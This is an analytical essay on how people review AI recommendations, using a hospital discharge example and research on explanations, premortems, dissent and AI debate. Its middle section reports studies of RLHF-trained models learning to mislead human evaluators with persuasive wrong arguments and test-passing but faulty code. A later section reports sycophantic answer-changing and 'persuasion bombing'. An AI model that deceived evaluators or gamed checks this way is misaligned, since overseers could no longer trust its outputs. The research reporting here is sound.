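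Explanations have a better chance of exposing a system that relies on something it should ignore, because reviewers can see the irrelevant factor. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

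The clinicians diagnosed two patients on their own, then six with AI predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The researchers randomly chose half of the clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction, which was an X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model.

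| AI shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians working alone had an accuracy of 73%. The biased model lowered their accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations made little difference to either effect.

Jabbour and her colleagues meant the explanations to make the models' flaws obvious. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, she said they showed a model "completely focused" on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. One biased model relied on low bone density in patients over 80. Michigan Engineering describes a case in which some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though the highlighted areas were outside the lungs.

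Explanations reduced the damage by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. Highlighting shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not why. A clinician who saw the fat tissue highlighted could have persuaded herself that the diagnosis was right, since obesity does raise the risk of heart failure. A plain sentence such as "this model tends to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients" might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

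These were score errors, and the clinicians could check them against the rest of each patient's information. If a picture of the fault did not help much, an explanation that leaves something out would probably help even less.

### When explanations help

Explanations have a mixed record more generally. Vicente and Matute note that the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that showed participants the AI's answer and then its explanation. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation, although their confidence rose over the course of the task. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better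 by always accepting its answer.

Some explanations do help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues as showing that explanations improve reliance when they reveal where and why an AI might fail. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) says in its literature review that the value of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to use, and that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers from language models. In both cases, checking seems to have become easier because the reader knew where to look or could compare a claim with its source instead of researching it from scratch.

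Suppose one bed-day prediction in 50 contains a serious error, and the nurse thinks catching one is worth 300 minutes of her time. Each check is then worth six minutes on average. If finding the relevant figures in the notes takes eight minutes, she will skip the check. If the explanation links each figure to the right line in the notes and cuts the check to two minutes, she will do it.

The same explanation does not make it quicker to phone patient A's daughter and ask whether she is coming to stay. It may even make the call less likely, because a nurse who has just confirmed every figure could feel she has finished checking. A link to the source can help with an unmeasured failure only if the source contains something the system did not use. If the link opened the full nursing notes, the nurse might see "lives alone" while looking for the blood results, but a link to the blood results alone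 would not show her that.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when the support behind them is weak. A hospital that adds source links to its screens should therefore find out whether nurses open them.

### Systems trained to win approval

Designers or researchers chose the wording and explanations in the examples so far, but training can also shape them. Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The metric is therefore predicted approval. If people approve of some wrong answers because they sound right, training could make such answers more common.

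Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

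The team then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question, for passages several thousand words long. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote.

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The paper's best-known finding concerns false positives, or wrong answers that evaluators accepted. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers they did not accept.

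| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Detection rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Wen and colleagues report the increases as 24% and 18%, but these are percentage points, and the number of wrong answers accepted rose by at least half in every case. With only two answers to choose from, readers would have accepted 50% of the wrong ones by tossing a coin. After the model was trained, they accepted more than 50%.

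The evaluators worked at least as hard on the later answers. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the wrong arguments had become more consistent and made better use of invented or selective evidence, and the wrong programs had become harder to read and tended to pass the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all of those tests but only 27% of the full set, while an earlier attempt that failed an evaluator's first test had passed 58% of the full set.

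### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented this as the unintended result of a standard training process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. During training on the question-answering task, the model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o's judgement, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage.

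A model in this position can still learn to argue well, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model cannot detect whether its answers are correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up picking the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected the setup for the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before it answered. Training now raised the share of correct answers from about half to more than 70%, whereas in the original setup accuracy had slipped while the reward went up.

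The shortened passages may not be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues restored the shortening and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must account for part of the difference. They did not retrain the version with task-specific ratings or the programming model, where they found a milder form of the same problem (about a third of the prompts were cut short). They also did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

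Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. In their reply, they say they deliberately built the flaws into the reward to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they say they did not intend it to go from fooling a reward model to fooling real people. They add that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, although the largest companies may be able to avoid this.

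The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model, because people who rate answers often skip the source, but it is less convincing about the model in training. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would normally let the model read it, and the paper did not mention that this model mostly could not.

The critique doesn't change the finding that human evaluators, paid more for correct judgements, accepted many more of the wrong answers after the models were trained. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, at least for question answering. The question is still open for programming, and both tasks used small models that are now several years old. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often it does so in practice.

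The flaw also makes the question-answering experiment more like a failure that the metric doesn't measure. Whether an answer was correct depended on a passage that the reward model was never given, so training could improve only what could be judged without it. A hospital could create the same conditions by tuning its tool's explanations to what nurses approve most often. If nurses rarely ask about carers, a tidy explanation that never mentions them would earn as much approval as one that does, and the rising approval rate would look like progress.

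## Surfacing the assumptions behind a recommendation

Even with confidence figures and explanations, the nurse had to work out for herself what the discharge tool had omitted. Assumption surfacing is a method for doing this, in which people write down what must be true for a recommendation to be right and then check it. The advice to discharge patient A today does not mention carers, but it is good advice only if he can cope at home. A nurse who lists such conditions may write that one down.

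### From strategy meetings to the ward

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff developed the best-known method for surfacing assumptions, strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST), to help business managers examine a plan before committing to it. *Assumptional Analysis*, a paper on the same approach, credits the idea of planning through debate to earlier work by Mason and C. West Churchman.

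The Cambridge Institute for Manufacturing's guide, *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, describes a method in which managers form groups of six to eight people. The members of each group should get on well, but the groups should differ in what they know and how they see the problem. *Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST)* (Gass and Harris, 2001) describes a version in which each group argues for a different strategy. Each group lists the assumptions behind its view, often by first listing everyone with a stake in the decision. It drops any assumption whose opposite would make no real difference, and rates the rest by importance and certainty. The groups then meet to compare and debate their ratings. If they cannot agree on an assumption, the organisation researches it before deciding.

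Intelligence analysts use a lighter method, the key assumptions check. They write down their current judgement and the premises it depends on, including unstated ones, and ask what would make each premise false. This is quicker because it needs no rival groups or second plan, but a team working alone has less protection against an assumption all its members share.

A hospital could combine the two methods in five steps:

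1. State what the system optimises.
2. List the people affected and what each stands to lose.
3. Write down what must be true for the recommendation to be right.
4. Rate each assumption by importance and certainty.
5. Check the important, uncertain ones with information the system lacks.

The fifth step is useless if the reviewer looks only at the tool's own data, which contain nothing about A's home.

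### Patient A's assumptions

The discharge tool optimises bed-days. The people affected include patient A, who could fall or go hungry; the patient waiting for A's bed; and A's daughter, who might have to take a week off work. The daughter is the most useful person to list, because working out what she could lose requires asking whether she has agreed to come.

The third and fourth steps might produce the table below. The ratings and costs are made up.

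| What must be true | Importance | Certainty | Who can check | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge today frees about three bed-days | Medium | High | Bed manager | 2 minutes |
| A is medically stable | High | High | Doctor, on the morning round | Nothing extra |
| A's medicines will be ready today | Medium | Medium | Ward pharmacist | 5 minutes |
| Somebody will help A at home this week | High | Low | A or his daughter | 8-minute phone call |
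| A can manage the stairs | High | Low | Physiotherapist | 30-minute assessment |

The fourth row shows the failure. The fifth would also show a problem, but the phone call takes less effort, and if nobody is coming, the nurse can stop the discharge without waiting for the physiotherapist.

The value of the call depends on how likely it is that nobody is coming. Suppose again that sending A home gains the equivalent of 3 bed-days if his daughter comes and loses 2 if she doesn't. Let q be the chance that nobody is coming. If q is below 60%, a nurse who cannot check should send him home. In that case, calling first avoids the loss of 2 bed-days whenever nobody is coming, so it saves 2q bed-days on average. With q at 20%, an eight-minute call saves 0.4 bed-days, or nearly ten hours of a hospital bed. With q at 1%, it saves about half an hour.

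Above 60%, the nurse should keep A in hospital unless she learns more. The call is then worth 3(1 − q), because it can spare him an unnecessary stay. It is therefore worth most when the decision is close, and nothing when she already knows the answer. SAST focuses on important, uncertain assumptions for much the same reason.

The rating is the weak point, because a nurse who takes it for granted that A's daughter lives with him will mark his help at home as certain and never make the call. People in the experiments on causes of death were often wrong when they felt almost sure, so a nurse's feeling of certainty is not enough. SAST partly deals with this by asking groups for the data and beliefs behind each key assumption. A nurse has good reason to skip the call if A said that morning that he has help, but not if the rating rests on a belief that most patients have somebody.

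A nurse with 30 discharges to review before noon cannot do all five steps for each patient. A mixed group could work through the first four once, when the hospital introduces the tool, and give the ward one or two questions to ask. Even then, 30 eight-minute calls would take four hours, so nurses would have to save the calls for patients whose own answers left some doubt.

### Telling people what a model lacks

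*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test of this idea on people using a predictive model. The researchers asked 664 people in the United States to estimate what houses had sold for. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model. The researchers had withheld three of these facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. This cut the model's accuracy from about 81% to 70%.

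Each participant practised on 12 houses, seeing the actual price after each estimate, then estimated 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing facts would raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half, which meant nobody could do well just by always guessing above the model.

One group received no prompt. A second received a prompt at the start that identified the three facts the model lacked. A third received the same prompt and, with every house, a reminder that highlighted the three facts and suggested taking them into account.

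The reminders changed how people made their estimates. They reduced by almost half the variation in estimates that the model's price and the three missing facts together did not explain. That reduction came entirely from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale, about a quarter of the sample. Without reminders, these people seem to have relied more on their own reading of the house. One of them, who had seen only the initial prompt, gave the missing information as a reason for ignoring the model altogether. Less experienced people who got reminders gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

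| Group | How much closer than the model to the actual price, on average |
|---|---|
| No prompts | $17,466 |
| Initial prompt only | $15,560 |
| Initial prompt and reminders | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, but neither prompted group was significantly more accurate than the group without prompts. Among less experienced participants, the initial prompt alone increased errors by about 0.035 standard deviations, a small effect that was only just statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompt made these participants trust the model less without showing them how to use it better. The reminders may have helped experienced participants, whose errors fell by about 0.09 standard deviations, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no effect.

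The prompts may have made little difference to accuracy because people hardly needed them. Participants had only eight facts to read, and feedback on the practice houses showed which ones mattered. Participants in every group learned to use the bathrooms and the rating, and 80% mentioned at least one of the missing facts when they described their method. Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to help more where people face hundreds of items and get no quick feedback. Hospital wards are closer to those conditions, but nobody has shown that the prompts would work there.

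The experiment was easier than the nurse's task in three ways. The researchers knew what the model lacked because they had removed it, whereas a hospital would have to find out. Participants also had the missing facts in front of them. And the model was predicting the right thing, since everyone wanted an accurate price. The experiment tested whether people can make up for missing inputs, so it leaves open whether they would notice a missing goal.

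### Noticing a gap and misjudging its size

Knowing that a model lacks some fact does not tell a reviewer how far to adjust its prediction. Suppose a house's price depends on something the model has, X, and something it lacks, Z:

price = a + bX + cZ

A model trained on X alone will already have absorbed part of Z's effect if the two tend to go together. Newer houses usually have better finishes, for example, so a model that knows a house's age has some indirect information about its finish. If the model has learned the average pattern correctly, the right adjustment is

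c × (Z − the average Z among houses with the same X)

Suppose each point on the finish rating adds $12,000 to the price. A house is rated 8, the town's average is 6, and houses of the same age average 7. The right adjustment is $12,000 × (8 − 7), or $12,000. Someone who compares the house with the whole town will add $24,000, twice the right amount.

Holstein and colleagues call this double counting. They did not observe it, but their experiment gave people little opportunity to do it. The model could largely infer only one of the three missing facts, the type of heating, from other features, and 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type. Less experienced people who had received a prompt tried to use the heating type during practice but had stopped by the test, presumably because they had learned from feedback that it didn't help.

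The nurse faces a different version of this problem. If her tool predicted readmissions, its figure for a frail man of A's age might already reflect that many such men live alone, and she could easily add too much for his lack of a carer. But a forecast of bed-days saved doesn't include harm at home, so she should count that harm in full. She has very little evidence for estimating its size. The people pricing houses saw 12 actual prices before the test began, while a nurse may never learn what happened to the last patient who went home alone.

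### Arguing over assumptions

SAST uses debate as well as lists. Researchers have compared its style of debate, dialectical inquiry, with two alternatives. In dialectical inquiry, one side presents a plan and its assumptions, and the other builds a rival plan on contrary assumptions. In devil's advocacy, the second side criticises the plan but doesn't have to offer another, and Cosier treats this difference as fundamental. In the consensus approach, people discuss the problem until they agree.

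In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared consensus with two methods that use conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. Groups that used either conflict method produced better assumptions and recommendations than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept their group's decision, and more eager to keep working together.

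Drawing up a rival plan may therefore be worth the effort when the aim is a good list of assumptions. On the ward, one nurse could plan for A to leave today and another for him to leave on Thursday. The second nurse would have to explain the extra days, and an obvious reason is to arrange help at home.

Conflict may help partly by bringing out what people already know. A follow-up study, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. The groups that used conflict did significantly better than that average, and the consensus groups did not. This is a modest standard, since a group can beat that average and still do worse than its best member. For patient A, though, the best-informed person may be a junior nurse who helped him out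 of bed, and a polite discussion could easily end before she spoke.

The wider evidence is less consistent. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes earlier results on the two conflict methods as contradictory, and Cosier calls the field evidence for dialectical inquiry inconclusive. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) tested business students and experienced managers on a management game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than the other two methods, and this time people were also more satisfied with it. Satisfaction matters on a ward because nurses will probably cut short a procedure they dislike.

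The groups in these studies did strategy exercises, and none of them reviewed a computer's recommendation. The closest comparison is research in which people received an expert's proposal and nobody argued against it. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both conflict methods had worked better than an unchallenged proposal.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

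A premortem looks for weak assumptions by starting with an imagined failure. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a version in which a leader briefs a team on a plan and then tells them it has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

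In one of Klein's examples, a military project was to supply software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster method that they had been reluctant to mention. People on the team knew about both the problem and its solution, and the premortem gave them a reason to speak.

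Popular accounts overstate the research behind the technique. In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Collins explains in *The premortem* that the researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. A team that would normally list ten reasons might list 13, and the three new ones could all be useless. Klein cites this study when he writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

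The Alliance for Decision Education later gave a stranger version of the claim, telling readers that a premortem gives them a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes". Nothing in the original finding supports that.

Later studies provide better evidence. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop and colleagues with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, who worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious problems the original planners had missed. A panel of senior academics judged the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they were better at finding the problems the original planners had missed.

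This is encouraging, because the nurse also needs to think of something that the people before her left out. The sample was smaller than it sounds, since 101 people make only about 20 teams. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) summarises a separate study of 111 auditors, in which premortems also produced more and better suggestions about how fraud might occur than brainstorming did.

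Much of the remaining research measures confidence. Collins reports that, among 178 students assessing a plan for a flu outbreak, a premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found a drop in an experiment with 53 students. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan deserves less confidence. If ward staff became equally doubtful about every discharge, they would keep more patients like A in hospital, but also more who were ready to leave.

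People may also imagine the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results or their own success at tasks such as anagrams. Those who did a premortem more often blamed their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Similarly, a nurse might write that patient A slipped on a wet step, but not that nobody on the ward had asked who would be there.

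The wording of the imagined failure could matter too. If the leader says only that the discharge tool has failed, staff may think first of score errors, such as inaccurate forecasts. A hospital could instead ask them to imagine that the tool has met every bed-day target for a year and still done serious harm. Missed targets could not explain that harm, so staff would be pushed to consider what the metric omits, although the studies here did not test this wording.

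### The limits of a list

A group can list only what one of its members can think of. If one of them knows that help at home can matter, they can ask about it and find out that patient A lives alone. But if the lift in A's building has broken down and nobody on the ward has met that problem before, a careful meeting could miss it. Even professional mechanics, when shown a fault tree with some causes removed, failed to account for most of what was missing. Including a community nurse, or asking A himself, would probably reveal more than another half-hour of discussion among the same staff.

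Writing reasons down can also distort a decision. Holstein and colleagues warn that asking experts to spell out their criteria can lead them to use criteria that are easy to state but less reliable. An experienced nurse may sense that A is frightened of going home but struggle to put that on a form. Prompting reviewers to use such impressions is also risky, because a doctor may misread the emotional state of a patient from a different background.

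A written list may also make people less frank. In discussing premortems on government strategy, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) worry that the results could leak and undermine support for a plan, or that people could use the exercise to water down the plan. They held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. A hospital can't do the same because it has to hand its findings from one shift to the next, and staff who fear a lawsuit may leave the most damaging assumptions off the list.

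Finally, a fixed checklist can become another metric. Suppose the hospital adds a box labelled "help at home confirmed" and reports how often nurses tick it. A nurse under pressure might tick it because A said that his daughter "should be around". The ward could reach 98% completion without anyone finding out whether she was coming, and managers would have a second reassuring number alongside bed-days. If the form asked for the name of the person staying with A tonight, it would be harder to complete without checking, and a few phone calls the next day would show whether the answers were true.

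## Questioning a recommendation adversarially

A checklist puts the same questions to every nurse, and a nurse who already agrees with the discharge tool can complete it in seconds. Adversarial questioning requires a critic to argue, before patient A goes home, that he should stay. The critic could be the nurse herself, a colleague, the discharge tool itself, or a second AI system. How much the critic can add depends largely on what information it has. A colleague who has talked to A may have heard that he lives alone, but the tool has no data on carers, so questioning it further won't reveal this.

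### Arguing with yourself

Having reviewers question a recommendation themselves takes fewer resources than any other form of criticism. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tested a way of doing this on students with firm views about the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. People with firm views usually find fault with the study they dislike and end up more convinced than before. The researchers told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Telling students to be fair did little, but having them ask the specific question largely removed the bias.

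Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found a similar benefit when they asked German car experts to value a used car. The researchers first mentioned a high or low price, and the experts' valuations moved towards it. The valuations moved less when the experts had to give arguments against that price. The Greek teachers who stayed close to a suggested mark of 5 might also have benefited from having to argue against it.

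The nurse could ask herself whether she would have objected if the tool had recommended keeping patient A for three more days. If she would have accepted either recommendation, she has no view of her own yet.

However, people in both experiments already had what they needed to argue the other side. The students had both studies in front of them, and car experts know what brings a price down. The nurse's screen shows a temperature and blood results, so when she asks why the discharge might be wrong, she may think of an infection and find no sign of one. She should also look for only one or two reasons, because struggling to find more could reassure her.

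### Deciding before the advice appears

A hospital can make a nurse think first by hiding the recommendation until she has recorded her own decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others on 199 people online. Participants looked at a meal and chose an ingredient to swap to cut carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. One group decided before seeing the suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only on request.

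These designs reduced, but did not eliminate, over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. This is awkward for a hospital, because nurses who would rather not think hard need the help most.

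A later study with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may make people stubborn without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The study was small, but its results fit how Douglas County's child-protection teams explained away scores that contradicted their initial decisions.

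When failures are rare, deciding first can block many sound recommendations for each additional wrong one it stops. Suppose it cuts the share of wrong recommendations a nurse accepts from 60% to 45%, and the share of sound ones from 95% to 90%. Among 1,000 discharge recommendations, 20 of them wrong, she would stop three more bad discharges and block 49 more good ones.

For patient A, the design has one advantage that these experiments did not test. A nurse who must plan his discharge before seeing any recommendation has to picture him leaving the ward, and she may then wonder who will let him in at home. But if the form she plans on shows only his temperature and blood results, she will probably consider the same things as the tool.

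### Giving a colleague the job

In the 1986 comparison of group methods, devil's advocates did better than consensus. But the comparison didn't show whether a critic assigned to object is as useful as someone who really disagrees.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups facing a sincere dissenter went on to produce more and better thinking than groups facing any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think up more support for their initial view.

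One likely reason is that everybody knows the advocate is playing a part. Group members can answer the objections without wondering whether they are mistaken, and then feel that they have heard the other side. However, a sincere dissenter can also be wrong, and these experiments measured the thoughts and solutions that dissent stimulated, not how many bad recommendations a group stopped.

A manager can find out whether any of his staff already disagree, though he cannot order a nurse to disagree sincerely. If he asks each of them privately whether A is ready to go home, the physiotherapist who watched A on the stairs may say no. She might keep quiet in an open meeting after a consultant has approved the discharge.

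If nobody disagrees with the recommendation, the ward could still assign an advocate to argue against it and give her ten minutes with A first. An advocate who works only from the discharge screen can argue forcefully and still discuss nothing but bed-days and blood results.

### What arguments against an algorithm do

Objections can change people's minds about an algorithm, although not always for good reasons. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested this in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, with two studies of roughly 500 American adults each, about 1,000 in total, all with management experience. Participants played an executive deciding whether to adopt an algorithm in two successive business cases, one about scoring job applications and the other about scoring loan applications. Each case ended with a worrying disparity. In the hiring case, 71% of the people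 the algorithm recommended for technical jobs were men.

In one of the studies, participants read an expert's report either for or against the algorithm before deciding on their second case. According to the negative report, the algorithm maximised only measurable business objectives, many important objectives were harder to measure, and ignoring them led to poor decisions. This argument applies directly to the discharge tool.

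Managers who read the negative report recommended the algorithm much less strongly than those who read the positive one, by about 1.1 standard deviations. But the negative report also contained three other arguments, including that the algorithm's recommendations favoured white men, so the effect of the argument about measurement is unknown. There was also no group that read a neutral report, or no report at all, before the second case, so the difference may have come from the negative report lowering support or the positive one raising it.

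The other study did have a group that read nothing. The remaining participants read either an opinion piece that treated bias in AI as inescapable or one arguing that algorithms can still be less biased than people. The researchers also told some randomly chosen participants how the company's existing process performed. In both cases, the existing process had a larger disparity than the algorithm.

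| What managers read | Change in strength of recommendation to adopt (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Bias in AI is inescapable | −0.28 |
| Algorithms can be less biased than people | +0.19 |
| How the existing process performs | +0.65 |

The figure for the favourable piece is only weakly significant. The comparison with the existing process influenced managers more than either opinion piece did. Managers who read that bias was inescapable also thought lawsuits and bad publicity somewhat more likely, and Cowgill and colleagues suggest that this fear caused much of the effect. It led managers to prefer the existing process even though that process treated women and minority borrowers worse.

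A critic who attacks only the recommendation can push a group into a worse choice. Keeping patient A in hospital has its own dangers, since older patients lose strength in bed and can catch infections, and someone else is waiting for the bed. His advocate should have to propose a rival plan, as in dialectical inquiry.

The style of an objection also mattered. Cowgill and colleagues gave some participants the same arguments with mathematical notation added, and attributed them to a physicist instead of a sociologist. When managers had to choose yes or no, those who read this version of the negative report were 0.21 standard deviations less willing to adopt the algorithm. The effect did not appear when managers rated how strongly they recommended the algorithm.

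Mathematics raised support for the positive report by only about 0.06 standard deviations, an effect that could easily be zero. The paper gives the increase as 0.27, but that is the difference between the effects on the two reports. If formulas helped either side, they helped the critics. A ward that wants good objections should therefore be wary of judging them by how technical they sound.

### Asking the system whether it is sure

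Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot to the discharge tool, and the nurse types "Are you sure about patient A?" The chatbot might apologise and recommend that he stay. She could easily conclude that she had caught a mistake.

Experiments on earlier language models suggest that she shouldn't. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues gave ten models classification tasks and then questioned their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. The same year, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged it. Newer models may hold on to correct answers much better.

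A model that keeps defending its answer can also mislead. Randazzo and colleagues studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem and tried to validate its answers. When the consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or pushed back, the model often argued harder for its original answer, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". The study covers conversations with one model from 2023, so it can't show how often professionals give in to such arguments. But the nurse may face the same danger if she receives a longer and better-organised case for discharge each time she objects.

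Whether a changed answer is informative depends on how often the system changes its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and that the chatbot backs down on 60% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones. If it backs down, the chance that the recommendation was wrong is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06/0.42, or about 14%

The nurse has learned very little, since the chance of an error was 10% before she asked. If the chatbot stands firm, that chance falls only to about 7%. A chatbot that backed down on 5% of right recommendations would be far more useful, because when it did back down, the chance of an error would rise to 57%.

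Even that chatbot would not help with patient A. It has no information about carers, so it is no more likely to back down when a patient has nobody at home than when he has someone. Its answer therefore doesn't change the chance that the recommendation is wrong because he has no carer.

A better challenge is to ask for something the nurse can check. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that every important decision by an AI agent should come with a condition that would have changed it. He argues that without this condition, an outsider cannot tell a reasoned approval from a rubber stamp. His examples are mainly his own software projects, which he says are not controlled evidence.

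The nurse might ask what would have changed the recommendation for A. If the chatbot mentions help at home, she can test that answer by telling it there is no carer and asking it to run the tool again. The tool would return the same three bed-days and the same recommendation, because it does not use that information. The test matters because, as Lumbroso warns, a system can state a condition that played no part in its decision. But if the chatbot mentions only blood results, the nurse still has to think of the carer herself.

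### Letting two AIs argue

A second AI can raise objections to a recommendation in place of the human reviewer. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to make false claims easier to spot, because each system has an incentive to attack the other's claims.

The early human experiments had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading one argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used longer exchanges between human debaters. Judges who could not read the text were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after "consultancy", in which a single expert argued for one answer that might be wrong.

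In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) then replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that debates between AIs helped people judge claims about COVID-19 more accurately than a single AI adviser did.

In the experiments by Michael and Khan, the debaters had read the text and the judges had not. This suits debate well, because an honest debater could quote the passage that settled the question. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that, at least when the judge is also a language model, debate beat the judge answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but had mixed results on other tasks.

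On the ward, only the nurse can get the missing information, by walking over to A's bed. Two AIs working from the tool's data can argue only about what those data contain. One might say that A's operation usually needs a longer recovery, and the other that his blood results are unusually good. Both could be right, and the nurse could judge the argument fairly without anybody mentioning his home.

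Giving the critic more information than the tool has would help more. If a nurse wrote "lives alone" on page 40 of A's notes, an AI that reads all 40 pages could quote it. The nurse could then stop the discharge in a minute. If nobody has asked A about his home, debate won't reveal that he lives alone, although a good critic might point out that this information is missing from the notes.

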